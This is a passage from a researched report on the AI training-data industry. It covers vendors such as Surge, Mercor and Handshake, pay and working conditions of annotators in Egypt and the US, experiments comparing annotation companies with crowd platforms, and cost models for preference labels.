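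Surge charges from 50% more to ten times more than its competitors, according to Contrary Research. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Neither Surge nor Scale has published its price per label, so outsiders can't calculate the exact difference between them.

Better accuracy can justify a moderate premium. If errors are random, a label's value is proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is its accuracy, so labels that are right 68% of the time are worth about 44% more than labels that are right 65% of the time. A label worth ten times as much as one at 65% would have to be right about 97% of the time. OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of the early summary comparisons, so accuracy alone could not have justified a tenfold price for that work. Such a price makes more sense for tasks that cheaper raters can't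 do at all, such as finding an error in an advanced proof.

Surge supports its case for careful selection with a study of GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments that workers in India had labelled by emotion. Surge's staff relabelled the comments in 2022 and judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong. For example, a sarcastic comment about cold food from McDonald's was labelled "love". People who know American internet slang are more likely to catch such mistakes. But Surge was judging a competing workforce against its own staff's answers, and better instructions might have prevented some of the errors.

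Surge charges high prices but has not kept every customer. Cohere, a Canadian developer, saw "big lifts" in performance from Surge's data but moved the work in-house in 2023. OpenAI stopped using Surge in 2025, though it continued to buy from other vendors. Sacra estimates that about a dozen customers provide more than $1 billion of Surge's revenue, so losing even one can be costly. According to Contrary Research, Surge also sells to Chinese developers. Scale refuses to do so and says it has turned down revenue as a result (Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*).

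### Selecting raters or supervising them

A good entry test greatly reduces the need for later checks. If 40 of 100 new raters are careless, they will have delivered 15,200 real labels by the time each has completed 20 hidden tests. If a stricter entry test lets in only ten careless raters, that number falls to 3,800. The stricter test costs the platform very little if applicants take it unpaid, though good candidates with other options may not bother to apply.

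But a test measures only what a person can do on the day. It can't detect a rater who later gets tired, rushes to beat the timer or sells the account, and it can't help a capable rater who misunderstands a new guideline. Surge still uses hidden quizzes and manual reviews after admitting people, which suggests that it doesn't consider selection sufficient either.

Software can do some of a supervisor's work, such as counting tasks, comparing answers and removing people with low scores, more cheaply than a team leader can. It is less useful for explaining why an answer was wrong, especially when the guidelines don't cover the case. Outlier assigned people to do some of this explaining. An anonymous reviewer on Handshake, the student job site, described a Slack channel for each project and team leaders who could answer questions. The same reviewer learned only after being hired that Outlier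 expected 15 hours a week, although the company promises no minimum in its public guide. The only penalty for missing the target was losing a place on the "Platinum coding team".

In early research projects, researchers agreed with Anthropic's lightly instructed raters about 63% of the time and with OpenAI's closely supervised raters 77%. The tasks differed in difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from supervision.

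Neither Scale nor Surge publishes the accuracy of its labels, which would be the most useful evidence. Surge's growth shows that developers will pay more for its data, but they may value its experts or speed as much as its entry tests. On the evidence available, selection can probably replace a lot of basic training and some review, but it can't replace checking the work or giving raters someone to ask, particularly on projects where the instructions change often.

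### Microtask platforms in Egypt

Some older platforms do little of either. They offer small tasks to almost anyone who registers, often for a few cents each. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed workers on two of these platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024. Their Arabic questionnaire received 639 complete responses and 308 partial ones. They also held focus groups on pay (11 participants) and professional identity (15 participants).

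The workers labelled images and text, transcribed recordings, rated advertisements and tested websites. Some also did promotional tasks such as liking posts or subscribing to channels. The most widely used platform was Microsoft's UHRS, which 385 respondents had tried. Workers can reach it only through other companies, such as Clickworker or Appen, which handle registration and payment.

About 76% of respondents were men, 74% were between 18 and 34, and 60% had a science or technical degree. One participant wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off their profile to get more tasks. Platform workers may therefore be as well educated as the annotators on a managed floor in India, but the platforms make little use of their education.

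Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above $1.01, the study's figure for average hourly pay in Egypt. But they earned only $58.76 a month, compared with a monthly minimum wage of about $147. A worker would need about 120 hours a month to reach the minimum wage at their average hourly rate, and the average respondent spent about 53 hours on the platforms. Some had other jobs and may not have wanted more hours, but three-quarters said they depended on platform income to pay their bills.

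A few high earners raise the monthly average. Nearly half of the respondents who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4% had made more than $300. Income also varied widely over three months, but the calculation counts missing months as zero, which may overstate the variation.

Getting paid could take weeks. One worker said that Clickworker held money from UHRS for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and that it then didn't reach a bank card until the start of the next month. Unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates transferred earnings for 120 respondents.

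The researchers recruited people through tasks on the two platforms, so they missed workers who had already left and probably reached more of those who log in often. The results also don't apply to Outlier or DataAnnotation, which have different tasks and pay. Raymond and colleagues call hourly rates "frozen", but their figure of $1.22 is 72% below the $4.43 they compare it with, from a 2018 survey by the International Labour Organization. That survey covered 75 countries, many of them richer than Egypt, so the comparison can't establish whether pay has changed.

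Workers help each other with problems that a team leader would handle on a managed floor. One participant had started about 20 Facebook and WhatsApp groups for people who use UHRS. But organising can be risky. Another participant remembered the platform banning a group of workers who had complained together about a pay cut.

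## Mercor and the hiring of professionals by the hour

Contractors for Mercor earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research. That was more than the microtask workers in Egypt averaged in a month. Mercor, an expert marketplace, recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers, engineers and other professionals for AI developers. It gives them supervisors, team chat channels and deadlines, but hires them as independent contractors with no guaranteed hours.

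Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023, when they were 19, to match programmers in India with American start-ups. They used WhatsApp and Google Sheets. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, of which they kept about 30%. AI companies then began asking for professionals who could produce training data, which became Mercor's main business.

Josh Dzieza's March 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine is the fullest account of daily work at Mercor. He interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

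### From the interview to the first task

An AI voice agent interviews each applicant by video for 20 minutes, asking about their résumé and following up on the answers. Some jobs also require a written exercise. According to Contrary Research, applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass counts for similar jobs. Katya, the former content marketer, found the interview strange but mostly pleasant.

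Mercor had held more than 100,000 of these interviews by February 2025, which would have taken one human recruiter about 17 years of full-time work. Because each extra interview costs little, the company has no reason to stop interviewing when it has enough people. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, November 2026) put Mercor's network at more than five million experts and described them as getting paid to train models. Mercor had earlier told Dzieza that around 30,000 people worked on the platform each week, fewer than one in 100 of that network. Unless the weekly number has since grown enormously, most of the experts can't be earning much.

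Successful applicants go through identity and background checks. They sign one agreement that sets out the terms of work and another that requires confidentiality and gives Mercor the rights to what they produce. They also install Insightful, a program that monitors their computer activity, and join the project's Slack channel.

The confidentiality agreement allows contractors to describe their work only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that this secrecy holds down pay, because contractors can't demand what their work is worth without proof of what they have done.

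### Supervisors and monitoring software

Mercor recruited heavily in 2025. People who joined that year told Dzieza that it paid better than its competitors and that they could take questions to a human supervisor. In Katya's first project, each task took several hours, and other contractors reviewed the result.

Later accounts are much more negative, with lawyers, scientists and designers complaining about contradictory instructions, compulsory video meetings and managers barely out of university. Chris, a television producer, said that a carefully worded request for guidance could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the advice to use his judgement. He could lose his place on the project if he judged wrongly.

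Mercor had about 200 employees in the United States in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*. Even if all of them, including engineers and salespeople, had supervised projects, each would have overseen 150 of the 30,000 contractors active each week. The Indian floors had one team lead for every eight to ten annotators. Some of Mercor's team leads may be contractors themselves, which would mean fewer contractors per supervisor.

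Staff could also get around the vetting. Mercor fired an employee who managed a project for Anthropic and accused him of embezzlement after he sent hundreds of thousands of dollars in "bonus payments" to his father and brother. A former colleague told Gazetteer SF that the project required doctoral-level knowledge of computer science, and that the father did most of the work because he was the only expert his son knew. The colleague said that irregular bonus payments were an open secret among early staff. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that the founders had not known about them.

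The time-tracking software Insightful times contractors to the second and prompts them if they stop typing for a few minutes. Mercor can deduct time that the program counts as unproductive. Data companies say they need this software to measure hours and to stop contractors from using AI to do the work, which would defeat the purpose of hiring a person.

Tight time limits can encourage the cheating that the software is supposed to prevent. One retail specialist had to write questions that a model would get wrong. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a question so that they couldn't answer it, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

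Chris turned off the timer while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. If a contractor spends seven hours on a task but records only five at $50 an hour, he earns about $36 an hour, and Mercor's records make five hours look like enough. A manager who relies on those records may set the next target even lower.

### Why projects stop and pay falls

People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. After a group of chemists, for example, delivers a batch of work, the project pauses while the developer trains a model on it and checks the effect. The developer may then want something slightly different, such as only organic chemistry, have enough data, or choose another vendor. Vendors often get little warning, so they keep trained people available without promising them anything.

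A change in the instructions can also lead to a pay cut. In an invented example, a vendor expects a task to take four hours at $85 an hour. It pays the contractor $340 and charges the developer $507, so its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work) is 33%. If new instructions raise the time to five and a half hours, pay rises to about $468 and the margin falls to 8%. Unless the developer agrees to a higher price, the vendor can restore its margin only by cutting pay to about $62 an hour or getting people to finish in four hours again.

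Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects continued. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and required her to find questions the model got wrong.

Katya's second project had worked much more like a crowd platform. Managers announced new tasks about half an hour ahead, and contractors rushed to finish as many as possible before the tasks ran out. Between batches, they asked the supervisors for more hours. Katya began leaving the dinner table when she heard a Slack notification.

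### Musen and Nova

Musen, a project for Meta, paid contractors $21 an hour, far less than Mercor's average, to watch videos from Instagram and Facebook and tag what was in them. About 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. One of them was Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual work in a year and believed generative AI was the cause.

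On 11 November 2025, Mercor told the contractors that the Musen project was ending because its scope had changed. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the contractors had expected it to last until December, although it had recently paused and some had lost promised hours. Mercor then offered them a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, a 24% cut. One contractor who switched said the tasks were nearly identical.

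Nova also offered much less supervision. Dzieza reports that contractors could find no team leads and that Mercor had deleted the support channels and blocked direct messages. One person's email asking for help went to everyone on the project, and more than a thousand people received the angry replies. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't recruit in those states but that people already on the project could continue. Their right to the minimum wage depends on whether they were legally employees, which contractors have asked the courts to decide.

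Mercor said Nova would provide "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". Foody said the job descriptions had made clear that Musen was temporary. Hagberg called the contractors' claims inaccurate but declined to comment further.

More hours could have made up for Nova's lower rate. Someone who earned $420 for 20 hours a week on Musen would have needed just over 26 hours on Nova to earn the same. Musen's hours had been shrinking, so some people might have earned more on Nova, but Mercor has not published Nova's hours. Musen's temporary status doesn't explain why Nova paid $5 an hour less for nearly identical work. If 5,000 people each worked 20 hours a week, the lower rate would save $500,000 a week. It is unclear whether Meta or Mercor would have kept that money.

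### How many hours contractors get

Mercor's contractors earn an average of $85 an hour, but the company's total payments imply that the typical contractor worked few hours. Contrary Research reports that Mercor paid contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025. Divided among 30,000 people, this is about $50 a day each, or about 35 minutes of work at that rate.

The table extends the calculation to 2026. The later rows assume that two-thirds of revenue went to contractors and that 30,000 people still worked each week at an average of $85 an hour.

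| Period | Paid to contractors per day | Average per person per week | Hours per week at $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | $350 | 4 |
| First half of 2026 | $2.3 million | $528 | 6 |
| June 2026 | $3.7 million | $852 | 10 |

Even $4 million a day would be only about $133 each, or just over an hour and a half of work.

These averages could hide large differences. An average of ten hours a week could mean that almost everyone had a small side job, or that 7,000 people worked 40 hours and the other 23,000 worked less than one.

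The hourly average is uncertain too. Ngo gives it as $90, and neither source explains how Mercor calculated it. If 5,000 of the 30,000 contractors earned $21 on Musen and everyone worked equal hours, the rest would need to average about $98 for the overall average to be $85. Mercor may have averaged the rates in its job listings, which would give a small project for surgeons as much weight as Musen. If the true average were $50, the estimate for June would rise from 10 hours to 17.

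### Why people take the work

The best-paid specialists earn up to $200 an hour. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody said that Mercor paid some poets $150 an hour, because a model can apply what they teach it for billions of users. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month from data work.

Many contractors have few alternatives. Chris lost a regular job outlining episodes of a television show and later learned that the company was using ChatGPT to do it. Data work became his only income. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, was thankful for the money at first but came to hate the monitoring and the evening rush for tasks.

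Others combine this work with a job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, recent graduates, and full-time employees who train models in their spare time. At $85 an hour, seven and a half hours bring in about as much as a 40-hour week at $16. A consultant with a salary may value that as extra income, but the hours are irregular and the work may stop any day, which is a much bigger problem for someone who depends on it for rent.

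Some people also like the work itself. Katya had fun testing the models on her first project and said it was "like having a real job". Many workers hope that learning to train AI will keep their skills relevant, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told The Wall Street Journal that she joked with friends about training AI to take her job, Futurism reports. The science writer John Horgan received a recruiting email from Mercor in November 2026 and called the offer a moral dilemma in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026).

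These interviews can't show how many contractors are satisfied. People with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter, and satisfied contractors may not want to risk breaking their confidentiality agreements. Hagberg said the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This is a reasonable response to complaints about pauses, but it doesn't address falling pay or unpaid hours.

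Katya eventually applied for a job at a coffee shop for the steadier hours. Then she got an alert on her phone that one of her projects had resumed.

### Handshake's student network

When Handshake started selling AI training data in 2025, it could recruit from the 18 million students and alumni, from more than 1,500 institutions, who were already on its job site. A few months later, its gross annualised revenue from this work was between $5 million and $10 million, according to The Information. That figure had reached $550 million by January 2026 and approached $1 billion later that year.

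A weak job market gave Handshake's users a reason to sign up. In August 2025 the company reported that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Like Mercor, Handshake finds the workers and checks what they produce, but it runs the checks on its own annotation platform. Its original business gives it especially good access to students and recent graduates, while Mercor's early advantage was its focus on experienced professionals.

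### What Mercor keeps

Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than its revenue for all of 2025, according to the financial documents that 茄子 describes. The contractors' two-thirds share came to around $409 million, which left $205 million for Mercor's staff, software, other costs and profit. If the contractors' share was between 60% and 70%, they received $368 million to $430 million.

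Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Contrary Research also gives a mark-up of about 35% for early 2024, which is equivalent to a margin of 26%, because a mark-up is a percentage of the contractor's pay and a margin is a percentage of the client's price. If the contractor earns $85 an hour, the client pays $115 at that mark-up, of which Mercor keeps $30, and $127 at a margin of 33%.

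Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remained its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from two-thirds to at most 44% in 2030. Hourly pay wouldn't necessarily fall, because Mercor could raise its margin by selling more software or the same data to several customers.

The annualised figure of $2 billion is based on June alone, when revenue was about $167 million. Revenue averaged $89 million a month over the previous five months. Mercor forecast an annualised rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, but it would need to keep winning very large orders to reach it.

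About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (also noted in 周, 2026, *揭秘Mercor*). Mercor expects start-ups and large companies outside the AI industry to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. Foody says Mercor is now helping such companies test AI agents on their own work and improve models with their own data. Its customers include the bank Citi, but such companies still provide only a small part of its revenue.

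### The breach and the $20 billion valuation

In March 2026, hackers breached Mercor in a supply-chain attack, meaning they got in through a supplier's software or services. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, 茄子 reports. Gazetteer SF counted at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach. A former employee blamed a "culture of speed over security".

Breaches are particularly serious for a marketplace like Mercor because it handles contractors' identity checks and tax forms as well as confidential tasks from competing developers. But Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta. Monthly revenue was $83 million earlier in the year, according to Gazetteer SF, and had doubled by June, so other customers must have more than replaced Meta's business.

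In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before the purchase, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. He therefore had an interest on both sides of the deal, because a higher price would benefit him as an investor in Deeptune but cost Mercor more.

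Mercor announced on 10 November that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Some of the money went to employees selling shares rather than to the company. The valuation is ten times June's annualised revenue and about 30 times what would be left of that revenue after paying contractors.

One of the new investors, the chip designer Nvidia, also buys data from Mercor for its open-source models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. When a customer is also an investor, its orders raise the revenue that helps to justify the price of the shares it holds in the supplier.

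### Sales to Chinese developers

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese AI developers among its customers there, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Chinese developers already spend an estimated $500 million a year with American vendors, about 7% of the estimated $7 billion market. EconoTimes notes that the figure covers a broad range of data services and that there is no separate estimate for training environments.

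In December 2026, the founders of Scale and Micro1, another expert marketplace, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Foody denied that Mercor was helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

Giving one developer's labels to another would be a clear breach of confidence. It is much harder to stop people from using what they have learned. A chemist who spends three months writing grading criteria for an American developer will probably write better ones for a Chinese developer afterwards, without copying any files. Describing Mercor's work for AI developers and other businesses, Foody presents such learning as an advantage: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

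Mercor's critics also have commercial reasons to attack it. Micro1 competes for the same customers, and Scale loses business by refusing Chinese orders that its rivals accept. Scale had already sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a Scale employee downloaded confidential documents about customers before joining Mercor.

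## Experiments on whether floors or crowds give better labels

The best experiments on this question used surgical images and photographs of doorways, where researchers can establish the right answer in advance. Very little of the evidence concerns preference comparisons, and no published experiment appears to have had a managed floor and a crowd platform judge the same pairs of chatbot answers. Meta noticed that its models' performance varied with the vendor, but it did not name the vendors or describe how they organised their raters.

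Results from separate papers are also hard to compare. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how workers were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and released the guidelines for 34%. When two papers report different agreement rates, the difference could come from the workers, their training or the difficulty of the items.

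### Annotation companies and Mechanical Turk

For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues asked people to outline the instruments in video frames of keyhole surgery. Four annotation companies supplied 156 people, most of whom worked full-time in offices. Another 708 people did the task on Mechanical Turk. Each of the five providers labelled the same 234 frames four times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 14,040 labelled images.

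The researchers scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. With the shortest instructions, the median score was 0.93 at the typical company and 0.67 on Mechanical Turk. A score of 0 counted as a severe error, and the typical company made 307 severe errors while the Mechanical Turk workers made 549.

After adjusting for image difficulty and differences between individuals, the researchers estimated that a company annotator's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker. On an image where a Mechanical Turk worker had a 50% chance of a severe error, a company annotator would have about an 8% chance. The raw counts differ much less, partly because they combine images that nearly everyone got right with images that almost everyone got wrong.

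The design helped the companies by giving each of their annotators 72 images to label, while each Mechanical Turk worker labelled four and so had little chance to improve. But the researchers refused to answer questions about the instructions, and the chance to ask them is one of a floor's main advantages. The two groups also used different software. Rädsch had previously worked for understand.ai, which sponsored the annotations.

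The Mechanical Turk workers had at least 5,000 accepted tasks and a 98% acceptance rate, but they took no entry test for this job. The result is therefore weaker evidence about platforms that test applicants, such as DataAnnotation.

### Price, review and instructions

The same group collected 57,648 outlines for *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) from 216 company annotators, 34 company reviewers and 708 Mechanical Turk workers. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, while the companies delivered no spam. Among the remaining images, every company's share without a severe error was more than twice Mechanical Turk's.

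The companies were also cheaper, at 24.5% to 81.5% of Mechanical Turk's cost for the same images. They delivered more than twice the share of images without severe errors, so each such image cost less than 12% to 41% of what it cost on Mechanical Turk. This conflicts with Miceli and Posada's observation that outsourcing companies charge much more per piece. Location may explain some of the difference, because the companies in the 2022 experiment employed people in low-wage countries.

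Another possible reason is the time people spend reading instructions. The longest version was 961 words and takes about four minutes to read. That adds a minute per image for someone who labels four images, but only about three seconds for someone who labels 72. If a platform splits a job among hundreds of people, the buyer pays for the reading hundreds of times, or the workers do it unpaid.

Review by the companies' own staff made little difference. A reviewer could change any outline before delivery, and Rädsch and colleagues compared the images before and after review. With the fuller instructions, the median overlap score did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained after review. Review was more useful when instruments were dark, overlapping or partly hidden, so a vendor with few reviewers should probably send them the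 hardest items.

Better instructions had a much larger effect. In the 2022 experiment, expanding the text from 168 words to 446 made no measurable difference, but adding example pictures to the longer text cut severe errors at all five providers, by a median of 34% and mostly on difficult images. The companies' reviewers may have missed so many errors because they worked from the same instructions as the annotators. A reviewer who misunderstands what counts as an instrument will approve an outline based on the same misunderstanding. For preference labelling, the closest equivalent to the pictures is probably a set of difficult pairs with the client's choice and the reason for it.

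Dai and colleagues at Peking University write that they helped review the labels for Safe RLHF. Their local firm tested about 200 candidates and kept 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The firm's quality team reviewed each batch and took unclear cases to the researchers, sometimes in daily meetings. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of that sample.

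A check like this is more reliable for catching a bad batch than for telling two middling ones apart. If the sample has 100 labels, a batch with a true agreement rate of 95% passes 99% of the time, one at exactly 90% passes 58% of the time, and one at 85% passes 10%. Dai and colleagues did not try the same work without these checks, so we can't tell from their project how much the checks improved the labels.

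### Clear rules and higher pay

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested instructions and pay together. They recruited 307 people on Prolific, a platform for research participants, showed each of them 100 photographs of building entrances, and asked whether a wheelchair user could get through each one without meeting a barrier.

One group received clear rules that barred steps at an entrance, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres, and required a handrail on a ramp. Another group received incomplete rules, which left out the handrail and the exact doorstep height. The last group was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half the participants in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

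| Condition | Correct answers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Not significantly different from clear rules |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Bonus available | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |

People with both clear rules and a bonus did best, at 86.7%. The bonus had no significant effect in the other two instruction groups, perhaps because the target was easy to reach. Someone who is right 78% of the time already has a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

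Clear rules doubled the value of each label compared with the general standard, as measured by (2p − 1)², where p is the label's accuracy, and took 15% more time. The bonus raised the value by 14% and the time by 27%, and the £3 was an additional cost. The rules were the better investment in this experiment, though a smaller bonus or a harder target might do better.

The comparison favours the rules because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone who thought a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible was marked wrong, though that opinion was reasonable. The experiment therefore partly measures whether people knew the researchers' definition. In preference labelling, too, the developer often decides what a good answer is, and raters can't follow that definition unless someone writes it down.

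### Raters who ask a chatbot

Online workers can save effort by letting a chatbot answer for them. The newest evidence of this comes mostly from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people each from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group as probable AI users, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. These figures are estimates, because nobody watched the participants work. The samples were also small, so the platforms' general rates could be quite different.

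Several checks worked well:

- **Copying and pasting.** The researchers flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question.
- **Asking directly.** On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted using AI after the survey promised that their answer would not affect their pay. The copying check had already caught about nine in ten of them.
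- **Odd open questions.** When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, such as Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants did.

Speed was a poor way to spot AI use. Suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, but the difference could be due to chance. The suspected users clicked the mouse about as often as the others. They did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question that chatbots answer easily (67% correct, compared with 91%), perhaps because they used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest.

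Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the signs of AI use but led to other problems. About 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Another check found no keystroke records for 14%, which suggests they had tampered with the page. On Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none after researchers asked people not to use AI, but this could be chance.

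Programs known as agents can complete an entire survey without a person. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested participants on seven platforms and found that between 6% and 41% failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific's own study of 5,200 people on ten platforms detected agents in at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk, according to its chief executive, Phelim Bradley. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the figure on Mechanical Turk was 16%. Prolific benefits from a low estimate, but the studies also used different tests, some of which careless people may fail. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single check reliably caught all nine agents tested,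 and that written answers best separated agents from people.

This is awkward for preference labelling, where the rater's response may be a single click. A rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot which answer is better and click its choice without copying or pasting. A written reason for each choice would give the vendor something to check, but it would also make every label cost more.

Automatic checks sometimes flag honest people. Prolific reports that 98.7% of the participants its check flagged in testing had used AI, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of those who had not. The first figure depends on how common AI use is. If 8% of raters use AI and the check catches 90% of them, about 7% of the people it flags will not have used it. A platform that suspends accounts automatically should give people a quick way to appeal.

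Secret AI use is harder in an office, where a supervisor can see the screens. But some floor raters work from home, and GlobalLogic's managers reportedly told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something. Pay may also affect whether raters use AI. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial with about 3,000 people that runs until the end of December 2026.

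### What a usable label costs

One way to get better labels from a crowd is to ask three people and take the majority. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

A floor can reach the same accuracy with one rater and some review. Suppose supervision makes the rater right 80% of the time. A reviewer checks a quarter of the labels and corrects four in five of the errors among them:

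0.80 + 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.84

The prices in this example are invented. Crowd raters earn $1.50 for each judgement, or $15 an hour at ten judgements an hour. The buyer rejects 10% of their judgements, which the vendor has to replace, and the vendor keeps a third of the price.

On the floor, a paid hour costs $20 for a rater and $24 for a reviewer, including taxes and supervision. Both judge ten pairs an hour when they have work, which is 80% of their paid time. Each label therefore costs $2.50 and each review $3, which adds $0.75 per label when the reviewer checks a quarter of them. The buyer rejects 5% of the labels. The vendor keeps half the price because it also has to pay for an office.

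Crowd price per usable label = (3 × $1.50) / (0.90 × 2/3) = $7.50

Floor price per usable label = ($2.50 + $0.75) / (0.95 × 1/2) = $6.84

The floor is 9% cheaper, but small changes can make the crowd cheaper instead. Each row below changes one thing and keeps accuracy at 84% or 85%.

| Change | Crowd | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.50 | $6.84 |
| The floor's utilisation falls to 60% | $7.50 | $9.12 |
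| The floor's vendor keeps a third of the price | $7.50 | $5.13 |
| The buyer rejects 30% of crowd judgements | $9.64 | $6.84 |
| The crowd platform asks a third rater only if two disagree | $5.94 | $6.84 |
| Crowd raters are right 85% of the time, so one is enough | $2.50 | $6.84 |

Idle time raises the floor's price enough that the crowd platform is cheaper when the floor's utilisation falls below about 73%. A floor therefore suits a developer with steady orders better than one that needs a large batch every few weeks. Spam raises the crowd platform's price, because the platform has to buy replacements.

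The third rater is often unnecessary, because another vote can't change the majority if the first two agree. Two raters who are each right 75% of the time disagree on 37.5% of pairs. If the platform asks for a third judgement only on those pairs, it needs an average of 2.375 judgements per pair instead of three and gets the same result. This change makes the crowd cheaper than the floor.

Easy tasks also favour the crowd. If untrained people are right 85% of the time, the buyer doesn't need voting, supervision or review. On the hardest tasks, voting can lower accuracy. When each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, so the buyer needs someone who knows the subject.

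Doubling every wage doubles both prices and leaves their ratio unchanged, but hiring in different countries can change the ratio greatly. A buyer that compares a floor in Nairobi with a crowd in California is mostly comparing wages. If the crowd raters earned $10 an hour, their price would fall to $5.00, and if the floor moved to a city where staff cost half as much, its price would fall to $3.42.

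A developer training a reward model may not need 84% accuracy on each pair. Three crowd labels on three different pairs cost the same as one majority label on a single pair, and are worth 59% more by the (2p − 1)² measure. This fits OpenAI's decision to buy mostly one label per pair for its summaries. Voting makes more sense for hidden test items and evaluations, where one wrong answer can affect many later decisions.

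### Errors that raters share

All these calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently, but some answers mislead most people in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two common examples: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

If each rater is still right 75% of the time but all of them get the same one pair in five wrong, the majority of three is right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding raters can never raise it above 80%. OpenAI found a similar shortfall in its summary project.

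Raters who use AI add another source of shared error. If two of the three raters ask the same chatbot and it gives both the same answer, that answer always wins the majority vote. The label is then only as accurate as the chatbot, although the buyer has paid for three people. The agreement rate also rises, so the data looks more reliable than it is.

Raters on a managed floor also share errors, because they all have the same training and ask the same team leader. A reviewer from that floor may miss these errors. The buyer can find them only by checking some labels against something the raters did not rely on, such as a calculation, an outside expert or its own researchers' judgement.

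### When disagreement is useful

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose two letters about a late parcel are equally accurate, but one is brief and the other is warm, and 60% of customers would prefer the brief one. A crowd that resembles those customers would split 60 to 40, and the reward model would learn a score difference of about 0.4. If a floor's guidelines call for brevity, its raters might choose the brief letter 98% of the time, and the difference would be 3.9.

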